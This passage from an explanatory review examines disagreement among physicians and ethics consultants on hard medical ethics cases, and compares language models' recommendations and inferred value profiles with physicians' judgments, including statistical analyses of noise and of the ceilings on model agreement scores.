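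A language model, GPT-5.2, drafted the cases from patients described in the medical literature. It also checked each draft against criteria requiring that neither option be clearly better, that there be no obvious compromise and that no clinical guideline settle the dilemma. The automated stages produced 287 cases, and physicians had time to review 110. One physician could approve, edit or reject a case, and a second then approved or rejected it without knowing the first one's assessment. They rejected 60 of the 110, commonly because the answer depended on clinical evidence, because the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority resolved the dilemma, or because the scenario was contrived. They edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, often heavily.

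Twenty-five American physicians, from third-year residents to retired professors, then answered all 50 cases online without seeing each other's answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244. The order of the two options was random, so chance agreement should be close to one half, which implies that two randomly chosen physicians agreed about 62% of the time. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The median entropy was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18–7 split, and the middle half of the cases ranged from about 22–3 to 16–9. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82% of the cases.

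Chandak and colleagues recruited their panel mainly through academic medical centres. It was a convenience sample of people willing to spend an unpaid hour on the survey. The researchers did not ask about formal training in ethics, so nobody can use these data to check whether physicians with such training agree more.

### Choosing hard cases lowers agreement

The kappa of 0.244 depends heavily on which cases the researchers kept. Suppose 80% of a hospital's ethics cases are fairly clear, and two physicians agree on 95% of them. The other 20% are hard, and they agree on 55% of those. Their agreement over the whole caseload is 87%. If a researcher discards the clear cases, agreement falls to 55%, even though the physicians' judgments are the same.

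VALUEPRISM excluded cases with obvious answers because such cases reveal little about which values a physician puts first. Its criteria also removed many cases that ethics consultants routinely handle, such as those that depend on whether a patient has the capacity to refuse treatment. The result therefore measures how physicians divide over balanced dilemmas, not how often they disagree in practice. Even so, the panel split 22–3 or more unevenly in about a quarter of the cases, so a dilemma that looks balanced to two reviewers may not divide a larger group.

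The two-option format probably lowered agreement further. In the case of the premature baby, the text rules out a time-limited trial of treatment, which many physicians might otherwise have chosen. The format also made physicians who thought both options were acceptable pick one.

Exam writers avoid dilemmas that divide experts, because they need questions with one defensible answer. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (Zelenski, 2026) used 200 questions on ethics, law and communication from commercial question banks for medical students and orthopaedic residents. GPT-4o got 70% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 89%, while the banks reported an average of 71% for their human users. Those scores measure how well a model knows the textbook answer, so they don't predict what it will recommend when physicians are divided.

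### Twelve models on the same cases

In January 2026 Chandak and colleagues gave each VALUEPRISM case to 12 language models ten times, telling them to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one option. Although the researchers used a setting that allows a model's answers to vary between runs, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. When they dropped the instruction to choose and retested ten of the models, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the options.

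The researchers also tested whether this consistency depended on the exact wording. Paraphrasing the ethically relevant parts of a case changed three models' answers less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of one of those parts, such as by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed the answer 23% of the time. The models were more sensitive to meaning than to wording, but most of their answers stayed the same even after a reversal, perhaps because other considerations in the case were enough to decide them.

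A model's consistency had no visible link to how divided the physicians were. The correlation between a model's entropy on a case and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 across the models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. This may be partly because most of the models' entropies were zero, which left little variation to correlate. It is also unclear whether a single physician's consistency would track the panel's disagreement any better, because the panel answered each case only once. Ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one physician than one answer from each of ten physicians. A physician might recommend comfort care for the baby every time and still know that many colleagues would not.

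The result does establish that asking one model repeatedly and seeing whether the answer changes will not show whether a case is controversial. The models' written explanations are more informative. On average they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, before making a recommendation. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a similar finding from a study led by researchers at Penn State. When several patients needed one available kidney, the models expressed little of the indecision that people had shown in earlier studies, though the comparison was not with physicians.

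### Inferring values from choices

Chandak and colleagues wanted to know which of the four principles guided each respondent. Instead of asking, they inferred it from the choices. Every option in VALUEPRISM has a tag for each principle: +1 if the option promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference Δ for each principle. The researchers then looked for the weights *w* that best predict a respondent's choices across all 50 cases:

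$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = w_A\Delta_{i,A} + w_B\Delta_{i,B} + w_N\Delta_{i,N} + w_J\Delta_{i,J}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of choosing the first option in case *i*, and the subscripts stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Suppose the first option helps the patient (+1 for beneficence) but overrides her wishes (−1 for autonomy), while the second respects her wishes (+1) and is neutral on beneficence (0). The first option's scores minus the second's are +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. A physician with a weight of 1.0 on beneficence and 0.4 on autonomy has log-odds of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, or a 55% chance of choosing the first option.

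A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%. For the physicians' pooled votes, the shares were 43.7% for autonomy, 28.6% for beneficence, 14.8% for nonmaleficence and 12.9% for justice. The conversion magnifies the differences between the weights. Autonomy's share is more than three times that of justice, but their weights differ by only about 0.32, so a one-point advantage on autonomy raises the odds of choosing an option only about 1.4 times as much as a one-point advantage on justice.

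The researchers next measured how far each model's shares were from the physicians' pooled shares, and how far each physician's shares were from those of the other physicians. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) were further away than 95% of the physicians. All four gave autonomy a share of between 6.1% and 12.8%, much smaller than the physicians did.

The other eight models fell within the physicians' range, but this was easy to do because each physician's profile comes from only 50 answers, and the resulting noise widens the range. A second analysis that allowed for this noise gave four of the eight at least an 88% probability each of falling outside the range. A single measure of distance also doesn't show the direction of the difference. According to the published profiles, all 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six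 gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians. If the models were like 12 more physicians, some of them should have given autonomy a larger share than the pooled physicians did.

All these profiles depend on the tags, and physicians often disagreed about them. Eight physicians who had helped to build or approve the cases tagged them again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed 59% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about whether an option affected a principle at all; only 17% were about whether it promoted or violated the principle. The researchers recalculated the profiles, changing a tag only where most of the physicians who rated it preferred a particular alternative. This changed 38 of the 400 tags, yet it changed the top-ranked principle for six of the 12 models, and only two models kept the same order for all four principles. The ranking of models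 by distance from the physicians was more stable. Claims that one model is closer to the physicians than another are therefore safer than claims that a given model puts beneficence first.

Profiles also change when a developer updates a model. In July 2026 the researchers ran the cases again on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT 5.2. Its usual recommendation differed from the older model's in six of the 50 cases, and its profile was just inside the physicians' range. The January results may not apply to models released since then.

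### One model advising many patients

Chandak and colleagues warn about a single model becoming the default source of advice. If physicians split 18 to 7 on a case and 100 patients in that situation each saw a different physician, about 72 would hear one recommendation and 28 the other. If all 100 asked a model that always answers the same way, they would all hear the same recommendation. A patient unhappy with a physician's advice can also get a second opinion, but asking the same model again will probably produce the same answer.

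The models' value profiles differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did, but this variety doesn't help a patient whose hospital or phone offers only one model. The researchers suggest that clinicians could consult several models, and point out that someone would then have to decide which models to include.

Variety among physicians is not always good for patients either. If the recommendation depends on who is on duty, the 28 patients who hear the minority view are not necessarily the ones whose values it fits. A consistent model could be an improvement if it collected information about those values and used it in its recommendations. The worry is strongest for a model that gives everyone its own default ranking, and a ranking that puts little weight on autonomy is a bad one to spread. VALUEPRISM did not measure whether patients or clinicians follow such advice.

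### Three smaller comparisons

An earlier study had found that models agreed with each other more than physicians did. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 write 1,248 multiple-choice questions based on the ethics manual of the American College of Physicians. The models answered all the questions, and 12 physicians answered a random tenth of them. Physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time, while the models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time.

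The data give only weak support to Soffer and colleagues' conclusion that models might be useful as consultants in ambiguous situations. A physician was about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician. The models had also written the questions, and may have shared an idea of the expected answer. Agreement was higher, at 81% to 84%, when a model answered questions it had written.

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, compared how five physicians and three language models answered 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. The physicians agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77), as did the models (0.73), but the two groups often gave different answers. ChatGPT matched the physicians' majority answer in 27 cases (kappa 0.32), LLaMA in 26 (0.14) and Gemini in 22 (0).

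The researchers then revised their prompts until they could remove no more of the differences, and the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. They measured this improvement on the same cases they had used to revise the prompts, so it may not carry over to new ones. Some of the revisions also made the question easier. In one case, a teacher had brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needed non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed, but no when the revised prompt asked whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority. The new wording pointed to the missing parental consent, which a physician reading the original would have had to notice unprompted.

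The most recent of the three studies, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 60 very short cases (median length 18 words) and had no human panel. Across the 59 cases that all five answered, pairs of models agreed 79.0% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest model, which answered yes to only 16.7% of the proposed actions, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the others. The published counts imply that the other four models agreed with each other 86% to 88% of the time.

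### Why these figures can't be ranked

| Study | Respondents | Cases | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | 25 physicians | 50 balanced dilemmas, two options | about 62% (implied by kappa) | 0.244 |
| *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering* | 12 physicians | about 125 multiple-choice questions | 55.9% | not reported |
| *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering* | 3 models | 1,248 multiple-choice questions | 76.8% | not reported |
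| Mugu and colleagues | 5 physicians | 44 yes-or-no cases on autonomy | not reported | 0.77 |
| Mugu and colleagues | 3 models | 44 yes-or-no cases on autonomy | not reported | 0.73 |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 5 models | 59 yes-or-no cases, very short | 79.0% | 0.55 |

The two panels judged different cases, so the table doesn't show that the physicians at the Mayo Clinic were three times as consistent as those who answered VALUEPRISM. The Mayo Clinic cases included questions with textbook answers, such as whether a surgeon may operate on a child's elbow without asking her parents when the operation can wait. VALUEPRISM's reviewers removed such cases. If the panels had swapped cases, the physicians who answered VALUEPRISM might have had the higher kappa.

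Guessing produces fewer matches when there are more options, so a 55.9% match rate on multiple-choice questions may reflect more real agreement than 62% on questions with two options.

Even within a single study, whether agreement is higher on easy or hard cases can depend on the statistic. Mitsuyama and colleagues labelled 17 of their cases easy and eight hard. The models' raw agreement was higher on the hard cases (80.0% against 75.3%), but their kappa was slightly lower (0.47 against 0.49). Neither difference means much with so few cases, and the confidence interval for kappa on the hard cases runs from −0.11 to 0.69.

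Comparisons are more reliable when both groups answer the same cases in the same format. On VALUEPRISM, pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases and pairs of physicians on 38% to 82%. Some of that gap may come from the method. Each model's answer was its most frequent one over ten runs, which removes random variation, while each physician answered once.

### Why agreement between models doesn't make them right

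If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser. Five language models are more likely to make the same mistakes than five strangers would be, because they learn from much of the same public text and their developers train them in similar ways to be helpful and cautious.

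The Mayo Clinic results show that agreement within a group is little proof that its answers are right. The models largely agreed with each other, as did the physicians, yet Gemini and the physicians' majority gave opposite answers in half the cases. If each of those cases has one right answer, one of two fairly united groups was wrong each time. The kappas measure only agreement, so they can't show which group it was.

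Models can also reach the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven cases in which all five models had said no, and found that the models' main justifications differed materially in two of them. The researchers wrote no reference answers for their cases, and they state that agreement does not establish ethical correctness. None of the three researchers who built the cases was a trained clinical ethicist.

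### Tests against ethicists

Searches found no study that compared the verdicts of practising ethics consultants and language models on the same hard cases. The closest is a small test in *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* by Sokol (2026), a medical ethicist and barrister, who gave three models 11 scenarios about professional boundaries. The scenarios are confidential, but Sokol uses them to teach clinicians accused of violations such as inappropriate comments to colleagues or sexual relationships with patients. Each model picked the best and worst response to each scenario. Four professors of medical ethics, all also doctors, had set the answers. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek scored 21.

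These scores show that the models chose the answers on which experts agree. They don't measure how the models handle harder cases, because Sokol dropped a scenario on which the professors disagreed. In that scenario, a doctor has told a relative about treating a celebrity and must decide what else to reveal. All four professors chose the same best response. Two chose the same worst response and the other two each chose a different one, so no answer for the worst response could have matched more than two of them. ChatGPT chose the same best response as all four and the same worst response as one.

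Other studies have had ethicists judge the models' responses. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) asked six ethicists to assess GPT-4's responses to eight vignettes. An ethicist can think a response well argued and still recommend something else, so these ratings don't measure agreement on verdicts. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes how a team that included an ethicist compared five chatbots on only three scenarios.

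A more direct comparison may be on the way. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested how language models handle dilemmas about rare diseases. It describes plans to have clinical ethicists and rare disease specialists judge the same vignettes, and reports that work with ethics committees at academic medical centres has begun. A language model wrote those vignettes too, and simulated experts gave the first round of criticism.

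## Where the disagreement comes from

Two consultants may give opposite verdicts because one is generally readier to stop treatment, because they see this particular patient differently, or because one of them would have answered differently a week earlier. In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman call differences between people's average judgments level noise, differences in how people respond to particular cases pattern noise, and changes in one person's judgment of the same case occasion noise.

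### Splitting up the variation

Suppose four consultants rate how acceptable it would be to withdraw treatment in each of four cases, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully), and rate the same cases again a month later. Each cell in this invented table holds one consultant's two ratings of one case.

| Consultant | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7 | 4, 2 | 9, 9 | 4, 6 | 6 |
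| B | 2, 4 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 9, 9 | 6 |
| C | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 8 | 4 |
| D | 1, 1 | 4, 6 | 8, 6 | 3, 3 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The total noise is the variance of the ratings for a single case, averaged over the four cases. The eight ratings of case 1 lie 3, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3 points from their average of 4, so their variance, the mean of the squared distances, is 42/8 = 5.25. The variances for the other three cases are 5.5, 5.75 and 5.5, so the total noise is 5.5.

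Level noise is the variance of the consultants' averages. These are 6, 6, 4 and 4, each one point from the overall average of 5, so level noise is 1.

Occasion noise is the average variance within cells. In eight of the 16 cells the two ratings are identical, so the variance is 0. In the other eight they are two points apart, so each is one point from their mean and the variance is 1. Occasion noise is therefore 0.5.

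That leaves the stable part of pattern noise. Consultant A rates one point above the overall average, so the prediction for A on case 1 is 4 + 1 = 5. A actually gave it 7 both times, two points more. If we average the two ratings in each cell, every cell misses its prediction by two points in one direction or the other, so stable pattern noise is 4. The parts add up:

$$\underset{\text{level}}{1} + \underset{\text{stable pattern}}{4} + \underset{\text{occasion}}{0.5} = \underset{\text{total}}{5.5}$$

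Consultants A and B give the same average rating, so neither is more willing to withdraw treatment in general. But A finds withdrawal most acceptable in case 3 and B in case 4, and their ratings for case 1 differ by four points.

The book's own formula has only two terms because it counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, as *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains to cancer doctors. By that formula, the level noise in the table is 1 and the pattern noise is 4.5. In a real study, researchers would also have to correct for the small sample before applying the results to other consultants.

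Most surveys ask each question once. With only the first ratings in the table, a researcher could still calculate level noise, which is again 1, but couldn't tell how much of the remaining 3.8 the consultants would repeat a month later. When a study uses a single case, as the Norwegian study did, researchers can't isolate even level noise, because a committee that looks strict may be strict only about that case.

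Criminal sentencing offers a real example. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 American federal judges about the sentences they would give in hypothetical cases. Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained 21%. Most of the other 34% came from judges reacting differently to particular features of a case, such as whether the crime was robbery or fraud. These differences followed the judges' views about what punishment is for and how serious each feature was. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so some of that 34% may be occasion noise, which is variation in how the same judge would sentence the same case at different times.

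### How often people disagree with themselves

The best evidence on occasion noise in moral judgment comes from lay people. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judged them again about a week later. On average, 14% of the answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other. In a third round, people who had changed their answers before were more likely to change them again, which one would not expect if they had found a good reason to switch. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion.

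If doctors waver as much as this, two doctors with identical settled views would still disagree 14% of the time. Pairs of physicians in the VALUEPRISM study disagreed about 38% of the time. If *d* is the share of cases on which their settled views differ, and they waver equally on every case, then

$$0.86d + 0.14(1-d) = 0.38$$

and *d* is about 0.33. So wavering would account for only about five of the 38 points. Even at 20%, the highest rate for any of the six dilemmas, *d* would be 0.30. This is a rough calculation, since doctors may be steadier than lay people and VALUEPRISM's balanced cases may invite more wavering than most. But it suggests that most of the disagreement is between people who would give the same answers again.

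### What makes settled views differ

Sibony and Sunstein attribute pattern noise to people's values, preferences and tastes, but gaps in knowledge can produce it too. A consultant who has never learned the law on advance directives will disagree with her colleagues on the same cases every time, just as one with unusual values would. To find the cause, researchers have to either examine the reasons people give or change what those people know.

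*Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations*, a paper on assessing disability claims, lists four ways evaluators can differ. They may collect different information, notice different parts of it, give those parts different importance, or apply different criteria. Giving every respondent the same vignette removes only the first difference, and not completely, because respondents have to fill in whatever the vignette leaves out.

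Missing facts are common in real consultations as well. *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* describes a volunteer service that works from written requests. One request concerned a patient in their 80s with failing lungs. After doctors removed an earlier breathing tube, the patient had asked to be allowed to die. The tube was now back in, and nobody knew what the patient currently wanted. The client favoured a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, while the consultants leaned towards comfort care. Someone who takes the earlier request as the patient's settled wish will read this case differently from someone who thinks it reflected a bad day. The consultants and the client disagreed, or one side gave no clear opinion, in 23 of the 37 cases where patients couldn't decide for themselves or it was unclear whether they could, compared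 with five of the 17 where patients could decide. The obvious remedy is to find out more, but if that isn't possible, consultants can at least state what they are assuming.

Prognosis is a similar source of disagreement. The physicians who advised on Mineko Sakata disagreed about whether she was dying. In a hospital, a specialist's opinion can reduce this kind of disagreement. In a study, researchers could ask experts to estimate survival before giving their verdicts, then check whether those with similar estimates agree. Ignorance of the law, found in some Norwegian committees, is easier to address because a lawyer or a one-page summary would probably be enough.

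Some consultants differ because they are answering different questions. Two might both think that stopping dialysis is best for an unconscious man, but one writes "stop dialysis" and the other, who sees her job as protecting the family's authority, writes "the daughter should decide". Researchers could avoid this false disagreement by asking separately who should have the final say.

Differences in the authorities that consultants rely on are harder to interpret. Turner and colleagues surveyed 95 consultants and teachers, recruited through two professional mailing lists, and received 451 references, 315 of them unique. This variety doesn't necessarily mean the field lacks a shared literature, because each respondent named fewer than five references on average. If everyone knew the same 50 works and listed five at random, two people would have only half a reference in common on average. The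 survey therefore can't show whether respondents had read different works or just remembered different ones.

The references clearly matter on one topic, potentially inappropriate treatment. Turner told Kusterbeck that two of the works people cited most were professional society statements on such treatment, and that they define it differently. Two consultants could each cite a different statement to support conflicting recommendations. A hospital could reduce this disagreement by adopting one statement as its policy, but that would not show that it had chosen the better one.

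Even with the same facts and the same policy, consultants may weigh values differently. The Japanese study of written requests repeats its lead author's earlier suggestion that American consultants put the patient's preferences first, while Japanese consultants put the patient's best interests first. That suggestion rests on the four experts who discussed Mineko Sakata, so it is only a hypothesis about the two countries. Training might lead consultants to weigh values more similarly, and a policy could tell them which value to put first, but neither would correct their judgment in the way that supplying a missing fact does.

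### Whether shared standards help

Research on decision-making capacity, a patient's ability to make her own treatment decisions, gives some idea of how a shared standard can affect agreement. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Marson and colleagues had five experienced physicians watch videotaped interviews and judge each person competent or incompetent, without giving them a legal standard to apply. Agreement was 98% for 16 healthy older people but only 56% for 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, with a kappa of 0.14. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* similarly found that capacity judgments by five doctors from different specialties varied significantly when the doctors used no standard instrument.

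Researchers at a psychiatric hospital in London had four experts read interviews with 55 newly admitted patients and judge each patient's capacity by the same definition. Under that definition, taken from draft English legislation, people lack capacity if they can't understand, retain or use the relevant information or communicate a decision. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, averaged 0.60. It rose to 0.84 when the experts judged a second set of interviews with the same patients, each with a summary of about 200 words of the patient's history. The raters had more practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement, but the result fits the idea that missing facts cause a good deal of disagreement.

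The gap between 0.14 and 0.60 doesn't measure the effect of the legal definition, because the patients also differed, and people with mild Alzheimer's are likely to be near the borderline. When the London raters discussed the patients they had disagreed about, they also found that the definition specified what to look for but not how much of it to require. Some accepted a stretch of good reasoning as proof that a patient could reason, while others took any serious inconsistency as proof that the patient couldn't.

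Differences of this kind can persist even among experts. When five experienced psychiatrists judged 555 interviews about taking part in research, the kappas for agreement between them were between 0.40 and 0.45, partly because some psychiatrists were stricter than others and they were only moderately consistent with their own earlier answers.

Standards have had a modest effect on sentencing too. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the expected difference between two typical American federal judges' average sentences fell from about 17% before national guidelines to about 11% in the years after. Comparing averages measures only differences in judges' overall severity (level noise), so it doesn't show whether the guidelines also made judges treat particular kinds of case more alike.

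Training has limits as well. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* describes an attempt to raise the reliability of psychiatrists' ratings from about 0.4 to 0.6 with a shared interview method. The interview allowed open questions, as it would in practice, so raters could interpret claimants differently. The researchers concluded that the ratings had many more sources of variation than they had been able to address. Ethics consultation probably has at least as many sources of variation.

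### What discussion does to verdicts

Discussing a case tends to bring people's moral judgments closer together. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, people rated moral dilemmas privately before and after a group discussion, and the variation in their ratings fell by a statistically large amount. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), thousands of people discussed controversial actions in groups of three. A mediation procedure helped the groups reach consensus, and so did members who were confident in a moderate view. These findings are mildly encouraging for consultants who see themselves as mediators.

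The convergence may not last. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Discussion moved their choices towards an even-handed split, but the effect disappeared when they went back to deciding alone. Giving away money differs from rating a dilemma, which may be why the two experiments had different results for private judgments.

Discussion can also move disagreement from inside groups to between them. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* found little difference in average verdicts between people who had deliberated and people who hadn't, but group members' individual verdicts clustered strongly around their group's decision. Ten consultants who are split five to five might, for example, form two committees of five. If discussion leads everyone on one committee to support stopping treatment and everyone on the other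 to oppose it, the ten are still evenly split, but a hospital with only one of these committees would see no disagreement.

It is harder to say whether the verdicts improve, because moral dilemmas have no checkable answers. Mariano Sigman and Dan Ariely, two of the researchers behind the study of three-person groups, reported in a TED talk that they had asked a crowd questions that do have such answers. The average of small groups' agreed answers was much more accurate than the average of individuals' answers before discussion. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the share of people who favoured the utilitarian option, which produces the best overall outcome, fell from 52.9% on first reaction to 43.7% after reflection and 37.0% after group discussion. A utilitarian would say that discussion made these judgments worse, and many other people would say it improved them.

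A committee could still improve in ways anyone can check. After discussion, its members might know the law better, hold fewer false beliefs about the patient or notice an option they had missed. To find out, researchers would need a record of each member's opinion from before the meeting. Wahid and colleagues recommend keeping such records for a different reason, to stop members from simply following one another.

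### Three readings of what is left

Consultants may still disagree when they have the same facts, know the law and are answering the same question. Calling this disagreement noise assumes that the variation is unwanted. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* separates predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which may not have one. An ethics verdict could be either. Agreement figures can't settle this, because the same split is compatible with each of the readings below.

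One possibility is that the case has a right answer and some of the experts have missed it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, and that people don't treat moral judgments like tastes. A diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without explanation, but we expect one from a person who condemns capital punishment on Monday and defends it on Tuesday. Consultants also gather facts, give reasons and try to persuade each other, which would be odd if there were no right answer.

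It is hard to know which consultant is right. We can identify a good weather forecaster by checking forecasts against the weather, but no later event shows whether an ethics consultant's advice was correct. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. It seems that we would already need to know the answers to identify the moral experts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take disagreement between equally competent people as a reason to trust neither side much, which is sensible but doesn't help a family that has to decide soon. The argument from incompatibility also applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because two consultants who recommend different options don't contradict each other if both options are permissible.

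Value pluralists build on that point, holding that several values can conflict with no single correct ranking, so more than one verdict may be defensible. On this view, careful people can rank the four principles differently without making a mistake. Turner's example is a method of organ donation in which doctors restart blood flow inside the donor's body after the heart has stopped for good. Prominent scholars and institutions disagree about whether it is ethical. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) similarly claims that disagreements among experts who rated chatbots' answers reflected different clinical philosophies, which averaging the ratings could not reconcile.

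But disagreement doesn't show that both sides are defensible. Experts can disagree because some of them are prejudiced or haven't thought hard enough, and a pluralist needs a way to exclude those verdicts. Turner names some points of consensus in the field, such as that parents may not refuse treatment that would save their child from imminent death. But consensus is an unreliable way to exclude verdicts, because professions have agreed and been wrong before. Pluralism also does little to excuse occasion noise, since a consultant who changes her answer from week to week for no reason hasn't found a second defensible ranking. If two options are equally defensible, the patient's values should decide between them.

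A third view is that a decision's legitimacy depends on how people reached it. Its proponents argue that even if no consultant has the authority to impose her own moral outlook, everyone affected can reasonably ask for a hearing. Guidance from the American Medical Association includes procedures of this kind. Consultants should try to balance the concerns of everyone involved, tell patients when someone else has requested a consultation, and seek their agreement to take part. Doctors who reject a recommendation should explain why. An outsider can check whether people did these things without first deciding what the right verdict was.

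Clinicians seem to value ethics consultations for more than the verdict. *Values, quality, and evaluation in ethics consultation* describes a survey in which 32% of those who had been involved in a consultation said it changed the patient's care plan, but 75% reported more confidence in the plan. That confidence doesn't show that the plan was good, and only 123 of the 277 people invited responded to the survey.

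A fair process can also produce a bad decision. Everyone at a meeting might be heard and then agree to ignore a refusal that the patient clearly wrote down while she was well. ASBH expects consultants to object to such a plan, which they can't do without some standard for the outcome itself. People also disagree about what a fair process is, as the American and Japanese experts did over whether to involve Mineko Sakata's grandson.

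## What expert disagreement limits and what it does not

When experts give different verdicts on the same case, no model can match all of them, so their disagreement limits the model's score. The limit depends on the scoring rule and is usually higher than the rate at which the experts agree with each other, though researchers have often assumed the two are equal. Under some conditions, a model can be right more often than the experts whose verdicts it learned from.

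### Matching one expert

Suppose a share *p<sub>j</sub>* of experts would choose option *j*. If we draw two experts at random, both choose option *j* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, so the chance that they agree on something is

$$A = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Suppose we score a model by drawing one expert at random and checking whether the model's verdict matches the expert's. If the model answers *j*, it matches with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, the share of experts who chose *j*. The model therefore does best by always giving the most popular option, and its expected score cannot exceed that option's share.

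The 25 physicians who answered VALUEPRISM typically split 18–7. With that split, two randomly chosen physicians agree (18 × 17 + 7 × 6) / (25 × 24) = 58% of the time. (Adding the squared shares gives 60%, because that formula assumes a very large group of experts.) A model that always gives the majority's recommendation matches a randomly chosen physician 72% of the time. This rate is higher because the model never gives the minority recommendation, whereas either physician in a pair may hold the minority view.

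The leading share is never lower than the agreement rate, and the two are equal only when the experts are unanimous or split evenly among the options they chose. With two options, the gap is widest at a 75–25 split, where experts agree with each other 62.5% of the time and a model can reach 75% by always giving the majority view. A model that behaves like one more expert can be expected to score the agreement rate. For example, if a panel of physicians splits 72–28 and a model gives the two views in the same proportions, it would match a physician only about 60% of the time.

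Over a whole set of cases, the ceiling is the average leading share. For VALUEPRISM, it can't be lower than the physicians' agreement rate of about 62%. With two options and chance agreement of one half, a kappa of 0.244 also means that it can't be higher than

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2} = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.244}}{2} \approx 0.75$$

which is the value it would have if every case split the experts equally. So a model scored against randomly chosen physicians like these could get at most about 75%, however good its judgment.

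The ceiling becomes 100% if the reference is a panel's majority verdict, because a model could predict the majority correctly every time. But a small panel's verdict depends partly on who happens to be on it. If 72% of all physicians favour an option, the majority on a panel of three will favour it 81% of the time, on a panel of five 86% and on a panel of 25 about 99%. Those are the best scores for a model that can predict what physicians in general prefer but has no information about who is on the panel.

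### Correlating with a panel's average

When experts give ratings instead of choosing an option, researchers usually report the correlation between the model's ratings and the panel's average. Suppose that each rating is the sum of two parts: the average that an unlimited number of experts would give the case, and the individual rater's own deviation from it. Call the variance of the first part across cases σ<sub>τ</sub><sup>2</sup> and the variance of the deviations σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>. With *k* raters the deviations partly cancel out, and the reliability of the panel's average is

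$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

Here ρ<sub>1</sub> is the reliability of a single rater. The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer.

A perfect model would predict the first part exactly. The covariance between its predictions and the panel's average is σ<sub>τ</sub><sup>2</sup>, and their standard deviations are σ<sub>τ</sub> and σ<sub>τ</sub>/√ρ<sub>k</sub>. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives √ρ<sub>k</sub>, the highest expected correlation any model can reach. The table uses 0.244, from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, as the reliability of a single physician.

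| Experts on the panel | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

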